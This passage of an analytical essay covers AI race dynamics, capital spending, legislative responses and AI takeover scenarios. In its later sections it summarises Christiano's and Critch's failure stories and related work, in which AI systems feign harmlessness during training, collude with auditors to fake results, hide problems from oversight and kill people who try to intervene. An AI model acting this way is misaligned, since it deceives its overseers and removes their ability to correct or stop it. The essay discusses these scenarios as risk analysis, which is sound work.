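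Other states have found it harder. A Utah bill with similar aims passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in February, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor later unseated a state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

### What voters reacted to

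American voters responded to AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. In one exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill whose provisions include protecting electricity customers from data centre costs.

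This partly supports the hope that disruption will move people to act, but it also supports Yudkowsky's remark that people react in their own ways. Voters could see a data centre being built and feel its effect on their bills more easily than they could judge an attack on a software company. Restrictions on data centres might slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but they don't make AI systems better behaved.

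The election did put people with stronger views on AI safety in charge of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses and that members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus, meant to assess incidents rapidly and advise Congress on how to respond. But new laws would normally need the signature of a president who prefers self-policing.

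### Speed and force

The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack.

| Response | Days after disclosure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | Proposed law |
| OpenAI announces its two-week pause | 28 | Voluntary act |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace | 53 | Statement, with a voluntary commitment |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | 70 | Voluntary promise |
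| Companies due to have auditors under the accord | 163 | Voluntary promise |
| Task force due to report to the president | 195 | Advice |
| Congress passes a law on frontier AI safety | None by day 135 (3 December) | Binding |

Four and a half months is a short time for a legislature, and Congress took nearly five times as long to pass Dodd-Frank. But AI development was already outpacing the institutional response, even in a year of ordinary economic growth. In the 70 days before the accord, OpenAI rated a more capable model Critical, cleared it for release, lost control of another agent and shelved the next version.

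Legislators can partly solve this problem by giving officials emergency powers in advance, so the slow debate happens before the crisis. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its original text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting. A revised outline from its Democratic co-author would let stricter state laws stand, but her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December.

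The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that preceded the bill by two weeks, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

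## Does early profit speed up the race?

Higher AI profits before superintelligence also make a pause more expensive. Once AI systems are useful enough to sell, their revenue attracts more investment and new competitors. The investment pays for chips and researchers, so the next systems arrive sooner. When several companies are close in the race, any of them that stops to check its work risks losing customers to the others. If all of this is right, the growth that is supposed to give society time to prepare also shortens that time.

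### Revenue and capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have barely changed their total planned capital spending for 2026 since the spring. A Financial Times count, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), put the total at $725 billion then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put it at $720–740 billion at the end of October, up from about $640 billion in January.

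| | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies, full year | $410 billion | $720–740 billion | Company results and plans |
| Capital spending, four companies, third quarter | $113 billion | $207 billion | Company results |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion (full year) | $16.3 billion (first half), about $17 billion (third quarter) | Share prospectus and company statement |
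| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter | about $3.5 billion (implied) | $10 billion | Unnamed person |

The third-quarter spending figures come from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Fitzgerald counts slightly more, over $210 billion. Anthropic's revenue to the end of June comes from the IPO prospectus it filed in October, as summarised in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). US rules require audited yearly accounts in a prospectus, but half-year and quarterly figures are usually unaudited.

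OpenAI's figures are less reliable because the company is still private. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the $10 billion figure to a person who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) also relies on unnamed sources, and its figure now looks too high. A $10 billion quarter amounts to $40 billion a year, and *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives a lower figure, though it names no source. The two companies also calculate revenue differently, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

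Little of this revenue is profit yet. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to press reports in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic's was $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that is an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's valuation.

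### How revenue brings in capital and rivals

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his reading of the prospectus. Its revenue since the start of 2023 came to only about $21 billion. Revenue therefore matters mainly because it convinces investors that much more will follow, so they supply capital long before the profits exist. The company planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56–63 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

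Much of that money is already promised to suppliers of computing power. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, which was more than its revenue, and spent even more in the first half of 2026. One of its contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly impossible to cancel, and Mowshowitz estimates the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

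Commitments on this scale make it harder for a company to slow down. A pause in training needn't reduce sales at first, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. But if those customers then left for a rival's better model, revenue would stop growing while the company still owed the payments it had committed to.

Revenue has also attracted competitors. SpaceX expects to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. OpenAI regained ground on Anthropic in the autumn with new models and steep price cuts, while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent.

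Investors could still refuse to pay for more. In the first nine months of 2025, the four big spenders spent 64 percent of their operating cash flow on capital goods. In the same months of 2026, they spent almost all of it, going by the figures in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. Further increases in spending therefore depend on savings, borrowing or selling shares. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after announcing their third-quarter results, which Business Standard interpreted as a sign of doubt about whether the spending will pay off. Bank of America still thought spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

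A crash would slow the race, but the data centres would remain, and whoever bought them cheaply could immediately use a great deal of computing power.

### How much speed the money buys

Extra capital buys more computing power, but it is less clear how much sooner that brings the next systems. If effective compute, the measure of progress in Davidson's model, normally triples every year, developers who raised spending on their largest runs by an extra 77 percent would gain about six months of progress. To gain another six months the following year, they would have to raise spending by the same percentage again.

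Even six months is an overestimate for 2026, because only part of the new capacity goes into training. Some of the money also went to higher prices rather than more chips. In the spring, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, and it attributed $25 billion of that to the rising cost of memory and other components. It still expected to be short of capacity throughout the year, and later cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering late. When factories and power stations can't expand any faster, extra spending by AI companies mostly raises the price of what they already supply.

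The link between profit and the speed of the race would become much stronger if AI took over AI research, because developers could then use extra computing power to run more AI researchers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to reach that point and an admission that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals.

### Altman's case for starting early

Altman has argued that moving quickly now could make the later stages slower and safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives soon but progress from there to more powerful systems is slow.

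The LessWrong post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the strongest form of the argument for speed, which is that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early. Its two writers didn't fully accept this argument, and they agreed that a late, slow takeoff would be safer still if people could count on getting one.

The first reason is overhang, the computing power that builds up when developers don't use all that is available. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year. If developers use all of it, their largest training runs also double every year. If governments instead forbid larger runs for four years while factories keep making chips, a developer can use 16 times as much computing power when the ban ends as before it began. That could produce the kind of jump that gradual progress is supposed to avoid. On this view,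 the leading developer might do well to use up the overhang even if superintelligence then comes somewhat sooner.

This argument works best if the supply of chips is fixed. Capital spending of more than $700 billion a year uses existing chips, but it also pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made. The two writers acknowledged that the overhang might not stay low "if race dynamics intensify". Even chips in constant use can create an overhang. A company that trains on a fifth of its chips and serves customers with the rest could train on five times as many almost at once by turning those customers away.

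One commenter on the post argued that the chip supply chain might be easier to slow than software, because it is fragile and spans several countries. Slower chip production would delay AI without building up unused computing power. The danger of overhang is therefore a good reason not to halt training while chips pile up, but not a reason to build chips as fast as possible.

A second reason for starting early is that a small number of developers can coordinate more easily. When the post appeared, the leading developers were all Western companies, most of them said they took AI risk seriously, and their need for computing power made them easy to identify. But the post lists stronger commercial incentives as something that could increase the number of developers, so early profit undermines the conditions meant to make an early start safe. Several of the best open models now come from China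 and are only months behind the leaders.

Governments could force companies to coordinate if they didn't agree to do so themselves, and another commenter expected governments to win any serious dispute with OpenAI. Someone replied that OpenAI had recently lobbied successfully against strict rules in the European Union. The commenter answered that the dispute had been about whether to treat GPT-3 and an image generator as high-risk, and that they plainly weren't. The exchange doesn't settle what would happen if companies had far more revenue to protect.

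The third reason is that time during takeoff may be worth more than time before it. Safety researchers could study powerful systems directly, legislators could respond to real effects, and everyone else could get used to living with AI. A commenter guessed that a six-month pause today would leave about three months less during takeoff, because developers would catch up on some of the progress they had missed. If so, the pause loses more than it gains if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much as a month now for alignment research. At that rate, the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of thirty.

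These figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that companies would use the later months for safety. If early profits also pay for faster research, they could shorten the period that the early start was meant to lengthen.

The most basic objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. One commenter argued that companies can make AI arrive sooner, but that how fast it improves after that depends mostly on the technology. Another replied by describing two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast, alignment is hard, and acceleration reduces the chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, overhang matters, alignment is only tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. The average chance of survival is then 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it.

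The example's result depends on its made-up numbers. If acceleration instead cut the chance of survival from 30 to 10 percent in the first world and raised it from 50 to 55 percent in the second, waiting would be better, with an average chance of survival of 40 percent rather than 32.5 percent. Altman's argument works only if acceleration helps a lot in some worlds and does very little harm in the others.

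### Whether competition weakens caution

The clearest evidence that competition weakens caution is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Transformer reported that month, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

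A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take over the frontier. But under the new condition, a company will pause only if it has a significant lead, and rivals tend to stay close together in a gradual takeoff. Christiano counts that closeness as a protection, but it also means the company will rarely have to pause.

Anthropic's behaviour since then is consistent with competitive pressure. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) described the release as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI.

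Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard its models, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". The prospectus warning is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves, because companies try to list everything that might go wrong before they sell shares.

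The best evidence against a speed-up is that OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model while Anthropic was ahead of it in sales. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly half in the quarter that included the August pause, but those sales came from models it had already trained, so any lost revenue would show up later. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat through October and November and that its quarterly performance was running almost 20 percent below its own projections. The delayed model may have contributed, but so may many other things.

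Anthropic's legal structure should protect it from impatient shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it has to weigh the interests of everyone its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors, and its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements would let Anthropic accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they wouldn't stop its customers from moving to a competitor.

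Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Every company would therefore benefit if all were more careful. But each would bear only part of the harm from its own accidents, so this gives them a better reason to support common rules than to slow down alone.

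### The United States and China

Governments would have reason to race even if nobody profited from AI, because they fear a rival will gain a military advantage. Commercial growth adds to the pressure by giving each country a larger AI industry to protect and by making a short lead more valuable.

If Chinese developers are about four months behind, a six-month American pause could end the US lead. That assumes they would keep progressing at the same speed without new American models to learn from. They may also depend on foreign hardware. US rules forbid selling the most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely, LaC News24 reports. The restrictions give Chinese developers a reason to stop relying on foreign chips. In December the Chinese company MiniMax released a model designed to run well on chips from Huawei and Alibaba,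 according to EconoTimes.

Short pauses give up much less of a lead. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted only about a fifth as long as a four-month lead. So rivalry with China is a poor excuse for refusing to pause for a few weeks after an accident, though it is a serious obstacle to pausing for a year without an agreement.

The two governments have barely begun to negotiate one. In September they agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Around the same time, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

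### Growth with and without coordination

Competition matters more here than growth, as a simplified example shows. Suppose six developers each have a model ready, and each release carries an independent 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Waiting six months would cut that to 1 percent. If all six release now, the total risk is 11.4 percent. If one waits, it falls only to 10.5 percent, and that company may lose customers to the other five. If all six wait, it falls to 5.9 percent and none loses customers to the others. Faster growth raises the losses from waiting alone much more than the losses from waiting together.

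The objection that early profit speeds up the race applies mainly to growth without coordination. Under an agreed limit on training, companies could keep earning money from their existing models. That revenue could help pay for a delay, because a company with steady income can wait more easily than one that has to keep impressing investors.

Growth still makes such an agreement harder to reach, because more companies have to consent and each has more to lose if another cheats. In 2023, before most of today's money arrived, a handful of Western companies could have agreed on a limit. By the end of 2026, an agreement would also have to cover SpaceX and the leading Chinese developers, and some of the companies involved had already signed contracts for computing power that run into the 2030s.

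## Does an economy run by AI become harder to take back?

A pause in training leaves existing AI systems in use. Removing AI from the economy would be a much bigger step, and rapid growth could make it bigger every year. Today's AI systems depend on people to generate their electricity, make their chips and repair their machines. After years of AI-driven growth, robots may do much of that work, so AI would depend less on people. Power grids, hospitals and ministries may also no longer function without AI, so switching it off would do people more harm.

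### What the argument requires

The argument holds only if firms and governments give AI the work that keeps the economy running, which they will do only if AI is better or cheaper at it. People must then lose the ability to take that work back, because they forget the skills or build things that nobody can operate by hand. AI must also become able to keep itself going, which takes robots that can run mines, power stations and chip factories. Finally, something must turn AI's position against people, such as AI systems with aims of their own or competition that rewards whoever ignores human interests. Otherwise people would depend on AI much as they depend on electricity, which makes them vulnerable but doesn't take away their control.

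Switching off all AI would remove AI's share of total output, and a general strike would remove the human share. Christiano's toy model, in which AI output triples every year, gives a rough idea of how quickly those shares could change if human output stayed constant.

| Time | Output lost if all AI stops | Output lost if all people stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before AI output matches human output | 1% | 99% |
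| 2 years before | 10% | 90% |
| 1 year before | 25% | 75% |
| When the two are equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 75% | 25% |
| 2 years after | 90% | 10% |

Most of the bargaining power shifts within four years. The shift would be less smooth in a real economy. If some essential tasks need people and others need AI, losing either would halt production, so the tasks that AI can't do would protect people's influence as well as slow growth. But suddenly shutting AI down could reduce output by far more than AI's share of it if nobody remembered how to manage without AI.

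A country that acts alone also loses much more. Suppose two equal countries are one year from the point where AI output matches human output, and one of them switches off its AI. It immediately loses a quarter of its output. Three years later, the other country's economy is ten times as large.

### Christiano's two routes to failure

Christiano takes this danger seriously, although he thinks gradual progress is safer. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways people could lose control of a world full of useful AI.

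One route, "going out with a whimper", arises because trial and error works best on goals people can measure. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether her victory would help create the society he wants. AI would make people much better at pursuing measurable goals. A police force could then lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors could watch their accounts grow while their advisers misled them about what the money achieved.

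For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would give it to AI. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time. Some states might slow their adoption of AI, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

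The other route, "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Such systems could do well in training because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Their incentives would change once so much was automated that people couldn't recover from many systems failing together. Christiano expects this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. People could guard against it by relying less on machines, but he thinks this might be very expensive.

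The danger is that many systems fail at once. Suppose a country relies on ten automated systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, five or more will fail in the same year about once in 40 million years. If all ten run on the same model and share a flaw that has a 1 percent yearly chance of showing up, they will all fail together about once a century. A country could lower this risk by using different models and keeping manual backups, but both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

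Christiano also describes a version without an obvious catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find it ignored. Their attempts to respond would rely on the same automated institutions.

Shulman complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that the essay obscured the story's ending, in which AI controls armed force. Christiano agreed that he had understated this. He added that the period when people could still change course might look brief to an onlooker, because he expected AI capable of catastrophe to appear only shortly before explosive progress. He thought a robot takeover might follow within about a year of people losing control.

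Shulman doubted that a halfway state would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, but that if they had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose almost everything. If he is right, dependence matters most when people first have AI good enough to help with alignment, because they would then need to be able to replace the systems already running the economy.

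### The story of the automated boom

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) shows how a society could reach that moment and fail to act. Outer alignment means giving an AI a training goal that matches what people want. In the story, AI runs factories, warehouses, construction and investment funds, and the economy booms. American defence officials don't know what a war would now look like, but their top priority is for the US economy to boom as fast as China's.

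Soon nobody can judge the factories' designs, so people judge the factories by their results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones make sure that messages from a city will still sound cheerful, then let the enemy take it. Engineers respond by penalising any deception discovered later and by adding cameras, satellites and auditors to check the auditors. These repairs work, much like the longer performance reviews Christiano described to Filan, but they also train the systems to ensure that no problem ever shows up in a report.

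About halfway through the story, people still understand enough to shut everything down and leave the new factories idle while experts investigate. But no country can do this alone without giving up any hope of defending itself. Life is also good, with beautiful new homes and better products, and the harm is hard to identify. Later, untraceable drones can kidnap and extort, so every city needs automated defences. By then, people can find out whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI. At the end of the story, the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it, and machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

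Christiano expected alignment to be somewhat easier than it is in this story, society to be less competent, and the outcome to be better. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the comments on the earlier essay, he had said his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

His stories are compatible with his preference for gradual progress because he is comparing it with faster progress, which he thinks has the same basic problems. In a fast enough takeoff, they would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. In his 2021 story, about three years pass between the first strange changes and explosive progress, and he guessed that the real gap would be between three and 30 years. He thought the story would be much scarier with a much faster takeoff and significantly less scary with a much slower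 one, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems. But he had written in 2019 that he was scared "even if we have several years".

But a longer run-up also gives people time to hand more of the economy over to AI, which they could barely do in a three-month takeoff. It makes them less vulnerable only if their understanding and backups improve faster than their dependence grows. In Christiano's story, people become better educated and have excellent AI tutors, but they still can't keep up with the automated economy.

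### How competition could push people aside

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that people could lose control without any single AI seizing power. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies. The web starts with software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated companies trade mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster, and within a few years they can operate without any outside supplier. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

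The web sells people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to challenge in court because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. In one variant, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

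Critch tells the story several ways to show that the order of events matters little. Companies can automate engineers before managers, and banks can lose their business to digital currencies or automate themselves. He compares the process to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. Shutting down one company or aligning one AI would therefore not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

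Competition explains why companies automate, but it is a weaker explanation for why they stop serving their owners. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument implies that a company with well-aligned AI could automate just as fully, trade in the same web and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished, which would include preserving the oxygen they need to survive. Critch's companies don't do this because their real goals are whatever their training happened to produce, so the outcome of his story depends in large part on misalignment.

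Even with well-aligned AI, competition could do serious damage, as pollution does. Suppose each of 1,000 companies earns its owners $1 million from something that costs the public $5 million. Every company gains by continuing, but society loses $4 billion overall. Governments normally limit such harms through taxes or bans. In Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. His argument is therefore most convincing for harms that cross borders and require many governments to act together.

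### When firms and states stop needing people

People have influence partly because others need them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that need. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control, but firms also depend on their work, and governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep enough of these people content, because they can strike, hide their income or refuse to fire on a crowd.

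If AI does most of the work, firms no longer have to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. A state that can fund itself by taxing automated companies has less reason to keep citizens productive and healthy, and if machines staff its security forces, it doesn't need soldiers' loyalty. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. In the toy model, a general strike two years after AI output matches human output would cut economic output by only a tenth, compared with nearly all of it today.

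AI could also produce much of the culture that people consume, and could manipulate people by exploiting their weaknesses. Losses in one area could therefore make it harder to resist losses in another. People might at first lose influence relative to AI while living well. Kulveit and colleagues call the extreme case absolute disempowerment and compare people's position in it to that of cattle on an industrial farm.

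The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway became rich from oil as an established democracy and remained one. A democracy that keeps fair elections could tax automated companies and share the proceeds, even if workers had lost the power to strike. The argument therefore holds only if elections also fail, either through manipulation or because officials stop obeying the results. The argument is most worrying for countries where elections are already weak.

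### How soon machines could manage without people

AI won't be physically independent until machines can build and repair the machines that AI runs on. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of rapid industrial growth once AI can do cognitive work. At first, people do the physical work under AI direction. Then robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and physical labour could double in days.

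Growth could be very fast even in the stage with human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would multiply output by about three, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Together these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. A tenfold rise over five years means growth of 58 percent a year, so this stage alone could easily provide the run-up that Christiano describes. People would still do the physical work during this stage and could refuse to do it.

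However, a refusal would have to be widespread, because an AI with money needs only enough willing workers to keep its own equipment running. People who need the wages may take the job, and they may not know that they are working for an AI that others are trying to shut down.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double the number of robots about once a year. Damon Binder, a physicist who used to study existential risk at Oxford, reached a similar figure by another method, which he explains in Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post AGI growth*. He used input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to work out how much steel, power and machinery it takes to produce more of them, and so how fast an economy could double in size if labour were free. He estimated roughly one doubling a year,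 even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Physical output now takes a few decades to double, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, which makes the same argument.

If robots start out doing 1 percent as much physical work as people, and that amount doubles every year, they would take nearly seven years to match people. But if the power stations, mines, chip factories and repair shops that AI needs take only 5 percent as much work as people do in total, robots could do all of it after a little over two years. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that robots can do every necessary job. A single missing skill in chip-making could keep AI dependent on people much longer.

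All these estimates assume that AI can already do the cognitive work, which in Davidson's earlier model happens only at the end of takeoff. People would therefore probably come to depend heavily on AI well before AI could do without people. In between, either side could badly hurt the other, and an AI that still needed people would have a reason to wait before turning on them. This is safer than one-sided dependence, but still risky.

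### Owners, critics and rebels

Growing dependence on AI would also be visible. Governments can see which hospitals have lost their manual procedures and require them to keep backups, but they can't regulate a takeover plot they don't know about. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a critique of a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, raises the question of why people couldn't respond to such problems as they emerge. It contrasts these problems with AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, where the risk may become obvious too late. Its guess is that Kulveit and colleagues' scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

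Another objection in the critique is that handing decisions to AI isn't always a loss. Aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than human officials, and might increase people's effective control, as a good lawyer does for a client. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. But clients can dismiss a bad lawyer. Handing over power is much riskier if people can't take it back, because they may discover only afterwards that the AI wasn't aligned.

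In the LessWrong discussion under *Gradual disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors agreed with much of a similar criticism and said that the process was worrying partly because it makes a takeover more likely. On that view, the ten-to-one comparison understates the problem, since some of the takeovers it counts separately would succeed only because people had already become dependent.

Shareholders, directors and ministers have a selfish reason to prevent this, because they want to keep their power, and they can use AI advisers to warn them before they lose it. If AI does what its owners want, at least some people will probably stay in charge. But this protects owners more than everyone else, since a few hundred people could keep firm control of the robots they own while everyone else loses the power to bargain.

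Competition among AI suppliers helps in a limited way. A hospital that distrusts one system can switch to another, so no supplier is indispensable. But the hospital can't easily go back to working without AI, and if every hospital switches at once, the remaining suppliers may lack the capacity to serve them. Rival systems could also monitor one another, as Christiano hopes, and those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a general collapse.

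Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive, including feedback that makes the danger worse but ignoring feedback that would limit it. He points to textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–12 and farm workers who broke threshing machines in 1830–34. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, so he doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent.

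People would resist, as Jedlička argues and the votes against data centres in November 2026 confirm. But the machine-breakers didn't stop mechanisation, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who would defend the technology because their jobs and wealth depend on it. In Critch's story, a public that depends on AI similarly makes a shutdown impossible without civil war. Resistance is therefore likely to do the most good early, while strikes are still disruptive and few people's livelihoods depend on AI.

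Older technologies show that lock-in can be strong without being permanent. Jedlička uses railway gauges as an example of how early choices constrain later ones. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before its Civil War, but a single standard eventually replaced them. Railway companies, however, could switch to another way of running trains, while people who wanted to take back an AI-run economy would have to replace the AI with human work that might cost much more.

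### How reversible adoption is now

In 2026 most of the economy could still do without AI. Many of the firms that use it may use it for only a few tasks, which staff could take back immediately. The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in August was about 0.1 percent of world output. If AI's share of output were that small, AI output in the toy model would match human output in a little over six years. But revenue understates the value of AI to its users and leaves out other developers.

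No one has yet tried to remove AI from an economy that relies on it. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection regulator objected, and the country carried on much as before, but the service was then only a few months old. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are not much of a test either, because its customers could keep using models it had already trained.

Dependence on AI is probably greatest inside the AI companies. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own count. If Anthropic had to switch Claude off because of a suspected fault, the company would lose much of the help it would want in investigating it.
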